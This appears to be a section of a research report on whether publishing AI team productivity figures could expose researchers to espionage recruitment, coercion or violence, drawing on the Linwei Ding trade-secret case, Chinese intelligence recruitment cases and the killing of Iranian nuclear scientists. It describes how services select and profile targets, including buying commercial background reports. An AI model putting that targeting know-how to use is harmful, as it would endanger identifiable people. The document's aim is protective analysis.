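Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the company's hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it. The indictment doesn't describe him as a leading researcher.

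From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first charges, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, and more than 1,000 in the later indictment. Their final count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). These covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work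 together as a supercomputer.

Meanwhile, Ding was pursuing a second career in China without telling Google. In June 2022, the chief executive of an early-stage company, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. The title and shares might have been remarkable for a Google engineer, though the salary would not have been. Ding spent almost five months in China that winter and helped Rongshu look for investors, who heard that he owned 20% of the company.

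By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, and an affiliated company later invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. Ding told investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's supercomputing technology. In December, he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure.

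Google noticed a new set of uploads that same month. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Its investigators then searched his past network activity and found the first uploads, about 19 months after he had made them. They also found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

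A grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The jury convicted him on all 14 on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation.

### Whether anyone found him through published information

Ding began copying 23 days before the first email about the Rongshu job mentioned in the superseding indictment, dated 13 June 2022. The discussions may have started before that email, since the messages indicated that the chief executive had already offered him the post. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that prosecutors placed the job talks within weeks of the first thefts. Bloomberg Government adds that Ding began looking for work in China in May.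 He was most likely already planning to leave when he started copying, though he may already have spoken with Rongshu by then.

The indictment doesn't show how Rongshu and Ding first made contact, or which of them initiated it. The company wanted to make AI software run faster on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. Its chief executive could have found him through a job profile, a mutual acquaintance or a job application. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone chose him because of a paper, a conference talk or a report on his team.

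Ding's later contacts are easier to trace. He applied to MiraclePlus himself, and IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that he promoted himself by citing his knowledge of Google's internal systems. He also wrote the talent-programme application. By then he was telling people in China about his access, so they did not need to search for an insider.

Many other people could have supplied similar documents. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied. According to the indictment, only staff with related duties could access the trade secrets themselves. Both claims may be broadly true, because most of the 1,255 documents were not among the charged trade secrets. The jury evidently accepted that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the 105 that were.

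If even a tenth of those 160,000 people had access to something valuable, a thief would gain very little from learning which team of eight had the best results. The hard part would be finding an insider willing to steal. A productivity report would not have shown that Ding was willing, and it might not have mentioned his kind of work at all, since infrastructure engineers support many teams without being credited with a particular research gain.

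### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government to organise the theft. Ding argued otherwise when he tried to have the charges dismissed, but the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected that argument, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors did have to prove that Ding stole the secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or an organisation it controlled.

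At trial, prosecutors presented the theft as the uploads that ended in spring 2023, but most of their evidence that Ding was interested in working with the Chinese government came from September to December of that year. At a hearing after the verdict, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn. An engineer might take files to start a company and only later think of the government as a customer.

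Prosecutors answered that the jury could reasonably have concluded that Ding had planned from the start to work with Chinese state bodies. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he had written to investors about Chinese government policy and was applying to the talent programme, so his intent would have been easier to prove. They argued that the uploads and the download were parts of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft, and Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

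In June 2026, Chhabria put off the question of intent but otherwise refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, a decision covered in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

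An acquittal of this kind means that no reasonable jury could have found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt. The judge may still have been unsure whether Ding had such intent. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually rely on communications, payments or a documented relationship to prove intent to benefit a foreign government. A covertly recruited source would be more likely to leave such evidence than someone who acted alone.

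Ding's clumsiness also seems to have helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent.

After the verdict, an FBI official called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic-espionage charges, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The ruling has since removed the espionage counts, so unless an appeal court restores them, the case should count as evidence of an employee stealing from his company to advance his own career.

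Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives $25,000. One figure probably has a misplaced zero, and only the written judgment can confirm which is correct. Either fine is far below the maximum of $250,000 for each theft count.

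Both sides are appealing. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four companies connected with MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The appeals are unlikely to reveal how Ding and Rongshu met, because the charges don't depend on it.

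### How Chinese intelligence officers chose aerospace staff

We can learn much more about selection from the case of Yanjun Xu, because the defendant was the recruiter. Xu was an officer in the Jiangsu provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. According to the Justice Department's announcements of his conviction and sentence, he used false names from at least 2013 to approach people at aviation companies. He usually started by looking for companies that led the field, then identified experts who worked there and had them invited to China, often to give a university talk. He and his colleagues paid their travel costs and a fee.

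One of Xu's targets was GE Aviation in Ohio, which made an engine fan from composite materials that no competitor had managed to copy. In March 2017, an official at a university in Nanjing invited a GE Aviation engineer to speak there. The New York Times Magazine reported that the first message came through LinkedIn. The engineer gave the talk and met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a science association.

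The FBI learned of the trip, and the engineer agreed to help its investigation. In January 2018, Xu asked him for system specifications and design information. The engineer sent a two-page document that the company had approved for the purpose. Xu then asked for a list of the files on his work computer and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting that April. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

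Xu's case is the closest match in the court records to the danger from a team-level report. Xu targeted GE Aviation because it was publicly known to lead in one technology, and he apparently found the engineer through a professional profile. A report showing that one AI team had produced most of a developer's gains could lead an officer to a much smaller group in the same way. The similarity ends at first contact, after which Xu needed months of messages and a visit to China to find out what the engineer could supply, and still misjudged him.

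Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese graduate student in Chicago, worked for the same provincial service, and Xu was one of his contacts. In 2015, Ji used American websites that sell personal information to buy background reports on eight people. He emailed the reports to an intelligence officer in files labelled as midterm exam questions. According to the FBI's complaint, all eight were naturalised US citizens born in China or Taiwan. All had worked in science or technology, and seven worked for US defence contractors or had recently retired from them.

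The eight names indicate that the service wanted people with useful access and a possible personal tie to China. It is unclear whether anyone ranked them by ability, and the complaint doesn't explain how the service first heard of them. The list is evidence about the service's methods and gives no reason to suspect people with similar backgrounds, since the filings accuse none of the eight of wrongdoing.

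Ji bought the reports to help the service assess people it was considering recruiting. Commercial background reports can contain addresses, names of relatives, and property and court records. An officer who had identified an AI team could cheaply buy similar information about each member.

Ji also tried to become an insider. He enlisted in the US Army in 2016 through a programme for foreigners with useful skills. He told an undercover agent that he hoped to gain citizenship and a security clearance, then work for an agency such as the CIA or NASA. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent and lying to the Army, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. The United States released Xu and Ji in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024.

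A related indictment from 2018 describes insiders chosen for their access alone, whatever their standing as engineers. US prosecutors accused officers of the Jiangsu service of using two Chinese employees at a French aerospace company's office in Suzhou to help hackers get into its network. One, a product manager, allegedly infected a company computer with a USB stick. The other was the office's head of information technology and security. The defendants were in China and have not stood trial, so these remain allegations.

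### Engineers who left for competitors

Most AI trade-secret disputes involve a departing employee and a competitor, not an intelligence service. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models. It alleged that he copied confidential files shortly after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

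xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring staff to get at source code and other secrets. It alleged that the same OpenAI recruiter had pursued more than one of its engineers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised one. Lin found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or had used what they took.

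These suits are weaker evidence than a conviction, because a company can make an allegation long before anyone tests it. They do show how a private recruiter might find the people it wants. The alleged approaches look much like Meta's open recruiting in 2025, and the alleged theft looks like a separate act by the employee. If that is right, a report on xAI's teams could have helped OpenAI decide whom to hire without making those people any more likely to take files.

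Prominent insiders can also steal trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski was one of the best-known engineers in Google's self-driving car project when he left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He had been in contact with Uber before he resigned, and Uber needed no help to identify him because his work had been public for years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the Google project, accused him of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving. He later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

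Chenguang Gong was a little-known engineer at a Los Angeles-area research company that developed technology to detect missile launches and protect fighter aircraft. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that he transferred more than 3,600 files from the company and was sentenced to 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. Like Ding, he had applied to a talent programme himself. According to his plea agreement, he applied repeatedly to Chinese programmes while working for earlier employers, and took about half of the files after accepting a job with a competitor.

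The table sets out what the records and allegations show about each choice.

| Case | How others found the person | Prominent? | Access | Who made the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Not established | No | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | Unclear for Rongshu; Ding for the start-up and talent programmes |
| GE Aviation engineer approached for Xu | Reportedly through LinkedIn, after Xu's service chose the company | No | Engine design information | The Chinese side |
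| Eight people in Ji's background reports | Source of names unknown | No sign of it | Mostly defence contractors' technology | The service selected them; filings describe no approach |
| Former xAI engineer | OpenAI recruiter, according to xAI | Not to the general public | Confidential material on Grok | OpenAI's recruiter, according to xAI |
| Levandowski, Google | Already well known in the industry | Yes | Self-driving car designs | Unclear; he and Uber were in contact before he left |
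| Gong, defence technology company | No finder known | No | Designs for military sensors | Gong, in his talent-programme applications |

Only Levandowski was prominent outside his workplace. Access appears in every row, but partly because someone without it has nothing to steal and so cannot become a defendant in a theft case. The Xu and Ji cases are stronger evidence that spies look for access, because the people an intelligence service chose to pursue in those cases had it, including some who never gave the service anything.

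### Why prosecuted cases are not typical

Investigators have to discover a theft before anyone can prosecute it, and clumsy thieves are easier to discover. Suppose that 50 insiders steal on their own initiative and intelligence services recruit another 50. If investigators catch 20% of the first group but only 4% of the second, because trained officers help their sources hide, the court cases will involve ten people who acted on their own initiative and two recruits. Court records would then suggest that 83% of insiders acted on their own initiative, when only half did.

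The percentages are invented, but Ding's case suggests the problem is real. Google did not notice his copying for the first year, and discovered it only after he uploaded more files and gave a public talk. A more careful person might have left with the documents and never appeared in a court record.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that at a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. If he was right, cases involving China make up a larger share of prosecutions than of thefts. The Justice Department's China Initiative also made such cases a priority from 2018 to 2022. An engineer who takes files to an American competitor is more likely to face a civil suit or a private settlement, which may leave little public evidence.

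Foreign organisers are harder to bring to court than employees in the United States. Xu was an exception because he travelled to Belgium. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes a more common outcome. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company accused of seeking DuPont's method for making a white pigment, and three of its subsidiaries. In 2014, a jury had convicted Walter Liew, the California consultant who sold the technology. When only the person in the United States stands trial, less evidence emerges about how the buyer chose its sources.

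To convict someone of trade-secret theft, prosecutors have to prove what the person took and with what intent. They don't have to prove how an employer or a spy first heard of the person, so they may leave this out even when they know it. The approaches appear in detail in Xu's trial because they were part of the crime. The lack of any such account in Ding's indictment is therefore only weak evidence that published information played no part.

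Court records also mostly leave out people who refuse an approach. The GE Aviation engineer appears in them because he cooperated with the FBI, but an engineer who ignored the same LinkedIn message would not. The cases, like the official warnings, therefore can't show how often a method works.

None of the cases here traces a recruiter's approach to a report on automated AI research, which is unsurprising because almost all of the conduct came before such reports existed. Ding began copying in May 2022, three years before agents took over much of the coding at Anthropic, and Xu was arrested even earlier. The alleged copying at xAI took place in mid-2025, when developers had published only general figures on AI's help with their research. The absence of a case so far is therefore almost no evidence about what effect publishing detailed team figures would have. A future prosecution of a recruiter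 could give much better evidence, because investigators who seize the recruiter's phone or laptop can often see what the recruiter read before making contact.

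## Threats and violence against identified scientists

The recruiters in those court cases mostly relied on money, flattery and false names, but states have kidnapped, threatened or killed some nuclear scientists to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Some people now argue that AI researchers could face the same danger.

### Attacks on nuclear scientists since 1944

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe their data on nearly 100 instances of what they call scientist targeting between 1944 and 2025. They count cases in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, puts their count at more than 100 scientists. Both figures may be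 right, since one instance can involve several people.

At least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950, the attacks have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

The definition covers much more than murder, including the Allied and Soviet race to capture German physicists at the end of the Second World War. It also covers a 1980 attack in which the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, allegedly bombed the home and company of an Italian engineer to warn Europeans against helping Iraq. In an earlier talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark counted 48 killings, which she said was a small number if killing scientists worked and a large one if it didn't.

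Jordan and Whitlark's article doesn't explain how they found their cases, and some deaths are hard to classify. Kreider and Momtaz (2011) report in *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* that Iran attributed one scientist's 2007 death to a gas leak, while a private American intelligence firm blamed the Mossad. Threats are probably undercounted, because a scientist who gives in to one has good reason to keep quiet.

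Jordan and Whitlark doubt that targeting nuclear scientists works. They accept that losing an expert may delay a programme, but think the loss is unlikely to destroy it and could make the government want the bomb more. These claims are hard to test because states attack scientists in the programmes that worry them most, often while also using sanctions, sabotage and air strikes.

### The killing of Iranian scientists

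Israeli officials told ProPublica that their agents killed at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 and barely missed another. They wanted to deprive Iran of expertise and discourage promising young scientists from joining its nuclear programme. In November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the programme's architect. Jordan and Whitlark count ten killings from 2007 until June 2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six, so specialists disagree about which deaths to count.

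On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day war by bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and the homes of its nuclear scientists. This time it claimed responsibility. The Israeli military named 11 scientists it had killed, and the Institute found reports of eight more deaths in Iranian media. The eight include one scientist's wife, and a prominent AI expert who may have died only because a bomb hit the building next door.

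*Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation by Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026), reports that analysts preparing Israel's target list identified the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran, then narrowed them to about a dozen. The Jerusalem Post reported that intelligence officials sorted scientists into four levels, placing those who had the most military expertise and would be hardest to replace in the highest. To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off* describes a November 2024 meeting of 120 intelligence and air force officials to choose more than 250 targets of all kinds.

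The strikes on the scientists also killed other people. Mekhennet and colleagues, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. One strike missed its target, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, and killed his 17-year-old son. Saber went to a relative's home about 200 miles from Tehran to mourn, and another strike killed him there eleven days after the first. The reporters verified 15 civilian deaths in that attack.

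Officials from Israel, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency think the war probably set Iran's programme back by years. They can't say how much killing scientists contributed, because the same campaign also wrecked the enrichment plants. The Institute argues that the deaths mattered a good deal. The 11 scientists were 60 on average, nine had worked on Iran's weapons project before 2004, and in such a secretive programme perhaps only a few people knew how the parts fitted together. Iranian officials replied that hundreds of others could take their places. By 2026, after a second round of strikes, the campaigns had killed dozens of scientists, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, but more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained in Iran.

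### Iran's charge that inspectors exposed names

For years, Iran has accused the IAEA of helping the killers of its nuclear scientists. In November 2011, its envoy said the agency had turned scientists into targets by publishing their names in a report on possible weapons work. Kreider and Momtaz found that the report named one scientist and alluded to researchers at three universities without naming them. The agency declined to comment. The five attacks and suspicious deaths they list all happened before the report came out, so it cannot have caused them.

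Two months later, a motorcyclist attached a magnetic bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan and killed him. Iran told the UN Security Council that he had recently met IAEA inspectors. The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* quotes an IAEA spokeswoman's response: "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." RFE/RL reported that Iran also blamed the Council's sanctions list, which names people whose assets and travel governments must restrict. Ahmadi-Roshan was not on that list.

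Iran repeated the charge in 2025. Three days before the war, an Iranian news agency cited an intelligence source who said captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing scientists' names to Israel, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* notes that the documents Iran had released by then were mostly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the IAEA. After the war, an Iranian diplomat in India claimed that IAEA staff had supplied addresses, according to Singh (2025), in *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called Iran's accusations "lies", but The Jerusalem Post shows that he was answering a charge about nuclear sites, which he said were already well known, so his denial doesn't directly address the names.

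Israel had much better sources than an inspector's report. In 2018, its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive, which records who attended planning meetings and what they said. Mossad recruits, both Iranians and other foreigners, watched scientists' apartments, and ProPublica reports that the final dossiers showed where in each home the scientist slept. This account comes from Israeli officials, who are mostly anonymous and have an interest in looking capable, but it fits the precision of the strikes. Nobody has published evidence that the IAEA supplied the names.

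Public records could still have helped, at least with senior people:

| Scientist | What was public before the fatal attack | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan | Not on the UN sanctions list | 2012 |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | On the UN sanctions list from 2007; named in the IAEA's 2011 report | 2020 |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | On the UN sanctions list from 2007; later head of Iran's atomic energy organisation | 2025, after surviving a bomb in 2010 |
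| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | On a US sanctions list from 2019; president of a large university | 2025 |

The overlap with sanctions lists doesn't prove that the attackers used the lists. Governments sanctioned these men because their intelligence services already considered them important, and Israel probably reached the same view from similar evidence. Ahmadi-Roshan's case shows that attackers could also find someone who appeared in neither a sanctions list nor a report.

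The accusation damaged inspections, whether or not it was true. After the war, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran could ensure the security of its facilities and scientists, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran had earlier objected to the publication of information that was much less personal. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012), Iran complained that the agency published confidential details such as the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. AI developers could similarly object to the publication of figures that expose nobody, and overseers could answer them more easily if they had never published anything that identified staff.

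### What missing names revealed in 1942

Leaving names out can also reveal information. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. They announced this in the American journal *Physical Review* and expected other physicists to respond. Early in 1942, while serving with the Soviet air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the university library to look for responses. He found none, and the leading American nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing on fission.

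Flyorov concluded that the United States had made the subject secret because it was trying to build a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. American physicists had indeed begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, at first voluntarily.

Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the story implies. Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained a report in 1941 that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible, and historians disagree about how much Flyorov influenced the decision to restart Soviet research. He was also unusually well placed to notice the silence, since he knew the field and was waiting for replies to his own paper.

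AI developers have made this kind of inference easier by crediting so many people for so long. If a company kept listing contributors to most of its work but dropped one team, an outsider could compare the new list with older ones and infer that the missing people were the ones the company wanted to hide. The inference is unreliable for any single person, who may have left, gone on leave or started managing others, but it becomes stronger when ten people who used to publish together disappear at once.

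### Frazier's case for protecting AI experts

Less than three weeks after the first strikes on Iran's scientists, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued that the United States has no clear strategy for protecting AI experts. In his view, AI progress depends on computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent, and the country protects the first four through measures such as export controls, cybersecurity and trade-secret law. AI experts are few and have great military value, so he thinks adversaries probably keep detailed lists of them.

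Frazier supports this mainly with evidence of what companies will pay, such as Meta's reported offers of $100 million. He also infers from the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek's staff that the United States could have delayed the company by stopping the 50 or so employees with American experience from returning to China, though he says he isn't endorsing the tactic. The inference is doubtful because he gives no evidence that those 50 did work their colleagues couldn't do. High pay is also weak evidence, since a company may offer it just to save the few months it would take to train someone else.

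His proposals range from expensive to fairly modest:

- a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, with guards and possibly relocation but probably no new identities
- subsidies for AI companies that improve their own protection of employees
- channels through which companies could tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about planned foreign trips and worrying messages
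- clearer international law on when a state may treat an AI expert as a military target

Witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year in today's money, by Frazier's estimate, and guarding people who keep their names would cost more. Protecting 1,000 researchers would therefore cost at least $80 million a year, a very small fraction of what the largest developers spend on computing. Choosing the 1,000 would be harder. The government would have to rank researchers by how much their loss would hurt, and an adversary would find that ranking more useful than any productivity report. Frazier acknowledges that moving experts to one city could also make them easier to find.

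Frazier is least convincing on the law. He cites a 1989 memo by Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, as concluding that attacks on key civilian weapons scientists would breach limits on assassination. But Parks concluded nearly the opposite about wartime, writing that the civilian scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been legitimate targets because their work was so important. This makes Frazier's call for clearer rules more urgent, since a state at war could cite an American precedent for attacking researchers who work on military AI.

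### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is the risk to the attacker. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, argues that states try to kill scientists out of desperation, when they see no diplomatic or military way to deal with an existential threat. Israel killed scientists openly only after it had crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah and much of Iran's air defence. No state could first disarm the United States in this way. A government that murdered researchers in California would risk sanctions, the exposure of its spies, retaliatory killings of its own researchers and possibly war.

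That restraint could weaken if a government believed that a rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless, but it would still have targets other than scientists. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival seems close to dominance. The methods it describes are mainly cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. A data centre is easy to locate, and destroying one may slow a developer more than killing several researchers would.

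Employment also matters. The 11 scientists on Israel's list had all worked at or with a defence research body that Israel and the United States regard as the centre of Iran's weapons programme. Most AI researchers work for private companies and build products that hundreds of millions of people use. Frazier acknowledges this and adds that armed forces increasingly rely on AI. A researcher who builds targeting software for an army has a weaker claim to civilian protection than a colleague who improves a coding assistant, but a report on automated research might describe both as members of a productive team.

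AI knowledge is also harder to destroy. Iran kept its weapons work in one secret organisation, while several American and Chinese companies build similar models, publish some of their methods and hire one another's staff. If one team were attacked, the others would keep working. If another team would have found the same improvement within three months, the attack could delay it by at most three months. Automation could shorten or lengthen that delay, depending on whether it makes the remaining researchers easier or harder to replace.

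Frazier's best reply is that an attack can do harm even if the people it removes can be replaced. He imagines an attack on a handful of experts at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area, after which others stay at home, leave the field or move to a country that protects them better. Israel tried to produce this effect in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security describes social-media warnings to a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Iran responded with its own threat in September 2025, when it announced that it held documents identifying 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* reports that nobody could verify this claim. For people in that position, having their names published is frightening even without an attack.

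### Pressure through relatives

States have threatened relatives far more often than they have killed scientists, and this kind of coercion is much easier for them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 people in 23 countries for *China Targets*. About half said that police or security officials in China had intimidated or questioned their families. Most were political activists or members of persecuted minorities.

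An American court case shows how such pressure works. In 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers brought his elderly father from China to tell him that his family would suffer if he refused. Later, two men left a note at his house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and spent ten years in prison. China wanted him on corruption charges, so the campaign did not begin with a report on his work.

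The evidence about AI companies is much weaker. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued that China could use relatives to put pressure on Chinese citizens at American AI laboratories, but it relied heavily on unnamed interviewees. Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff, but only in general terms. The danger is plausible, since the Chinese government has pressured other people through their relatives and many AI researchers have family in China. Those researchers would be the victims, so the danger is a reason to help them and not evidence that any of them is disloyal.

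A report could still narrow a hostile government's search for relatives to threaten. Suppose that 10% of a developer's 1,500 researchers have family within that government's reach. Without a report, the government would have 150 people to consider and little idea which of them did important work. If a report led it to a team of eight, the chance that at least one member had family within reach would be about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), assuming that such researchers were spread evenly through the company. The government would have far fewer people to investigate, though it would often find no relatives it could threaten.

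### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

Governments can also restrict their own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the researchers and entrepreneurs might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive for leverage, which officials believed had happened when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip to officials when they returned. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

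These limits came after DeepSeek's models had made the company famous. Its researchers therefore had less freedom once they were better known, although prominence has given some OpenAI researchers more power to defy their managers. A report that identified a Chinese team as vital could expose its members to restrictions at home before any foreign intelligence service approached them. Frazier makes a related point about Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who died in prison after his own government arrested him in 1940 despite his value to the country.

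### Threats against AI company staff

The clearest attacks on AI companies in the United States have come from angry individuals. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Wired reported that the company told employees to remove their badges and avoid wearing clothes with its logo when they left. That advice would have made sense for employees on any team, because someone looking for OpenAI staff could wait outside.

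In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old suspect at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Federal prosecutors said he carried a document opposing AI that included names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. If so, he had looked for people who run or fund the companies, whose names were already in the news. A figure for a research team's output would not have helped him much. But a report, or the coverage of it, could make an engineer a target for someone like him if it made that engineer the public face of machines replacing people.

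In 2026, a theory that spread online, claiming an unknown enemy was behind the deaths and disappearances of several American scientists, led to a federal investigation. Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* found that most of these people worked in unrelated fields with different levels of access, and that the individual cases had more plausible explanations.

States have openly threatened technology workers during war. In spring 2026, while Iran was fighting the United States and Israel, its Revolutionary Guards declared that the Middle Eastern operations of American companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were targets, and told employees to leave their workplaces. Iranian drones had already damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Because the Guards targeted companies and buildings, the people most at risk were those who worked there, including technicians and security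 staff who did not develop AI models.

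## Protecting staff through personnel security and report design

A developer can protect its researchers both before and after an outsider learns their names. Report writers can make it harder to single out a team and identify its members. Personnel security, which includes vetting, travel briefings and the reporting of suspicious contacts, makes attempts at recruitment or coercion less likely to succeed and limits the damage if they do. It also helps researchers whom outsiders find through papers, former colleagues or job profiles rather than through a report.

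### What each measure does

Vetting means checking a person's identity, work history and sometimes finances before hiring them. It works best against people who apply under a false identity or already work for someone else. It helps much less when someone approaches an employee after they are hired. Google hired Linwei Ding about three years before his first known job talks in China, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

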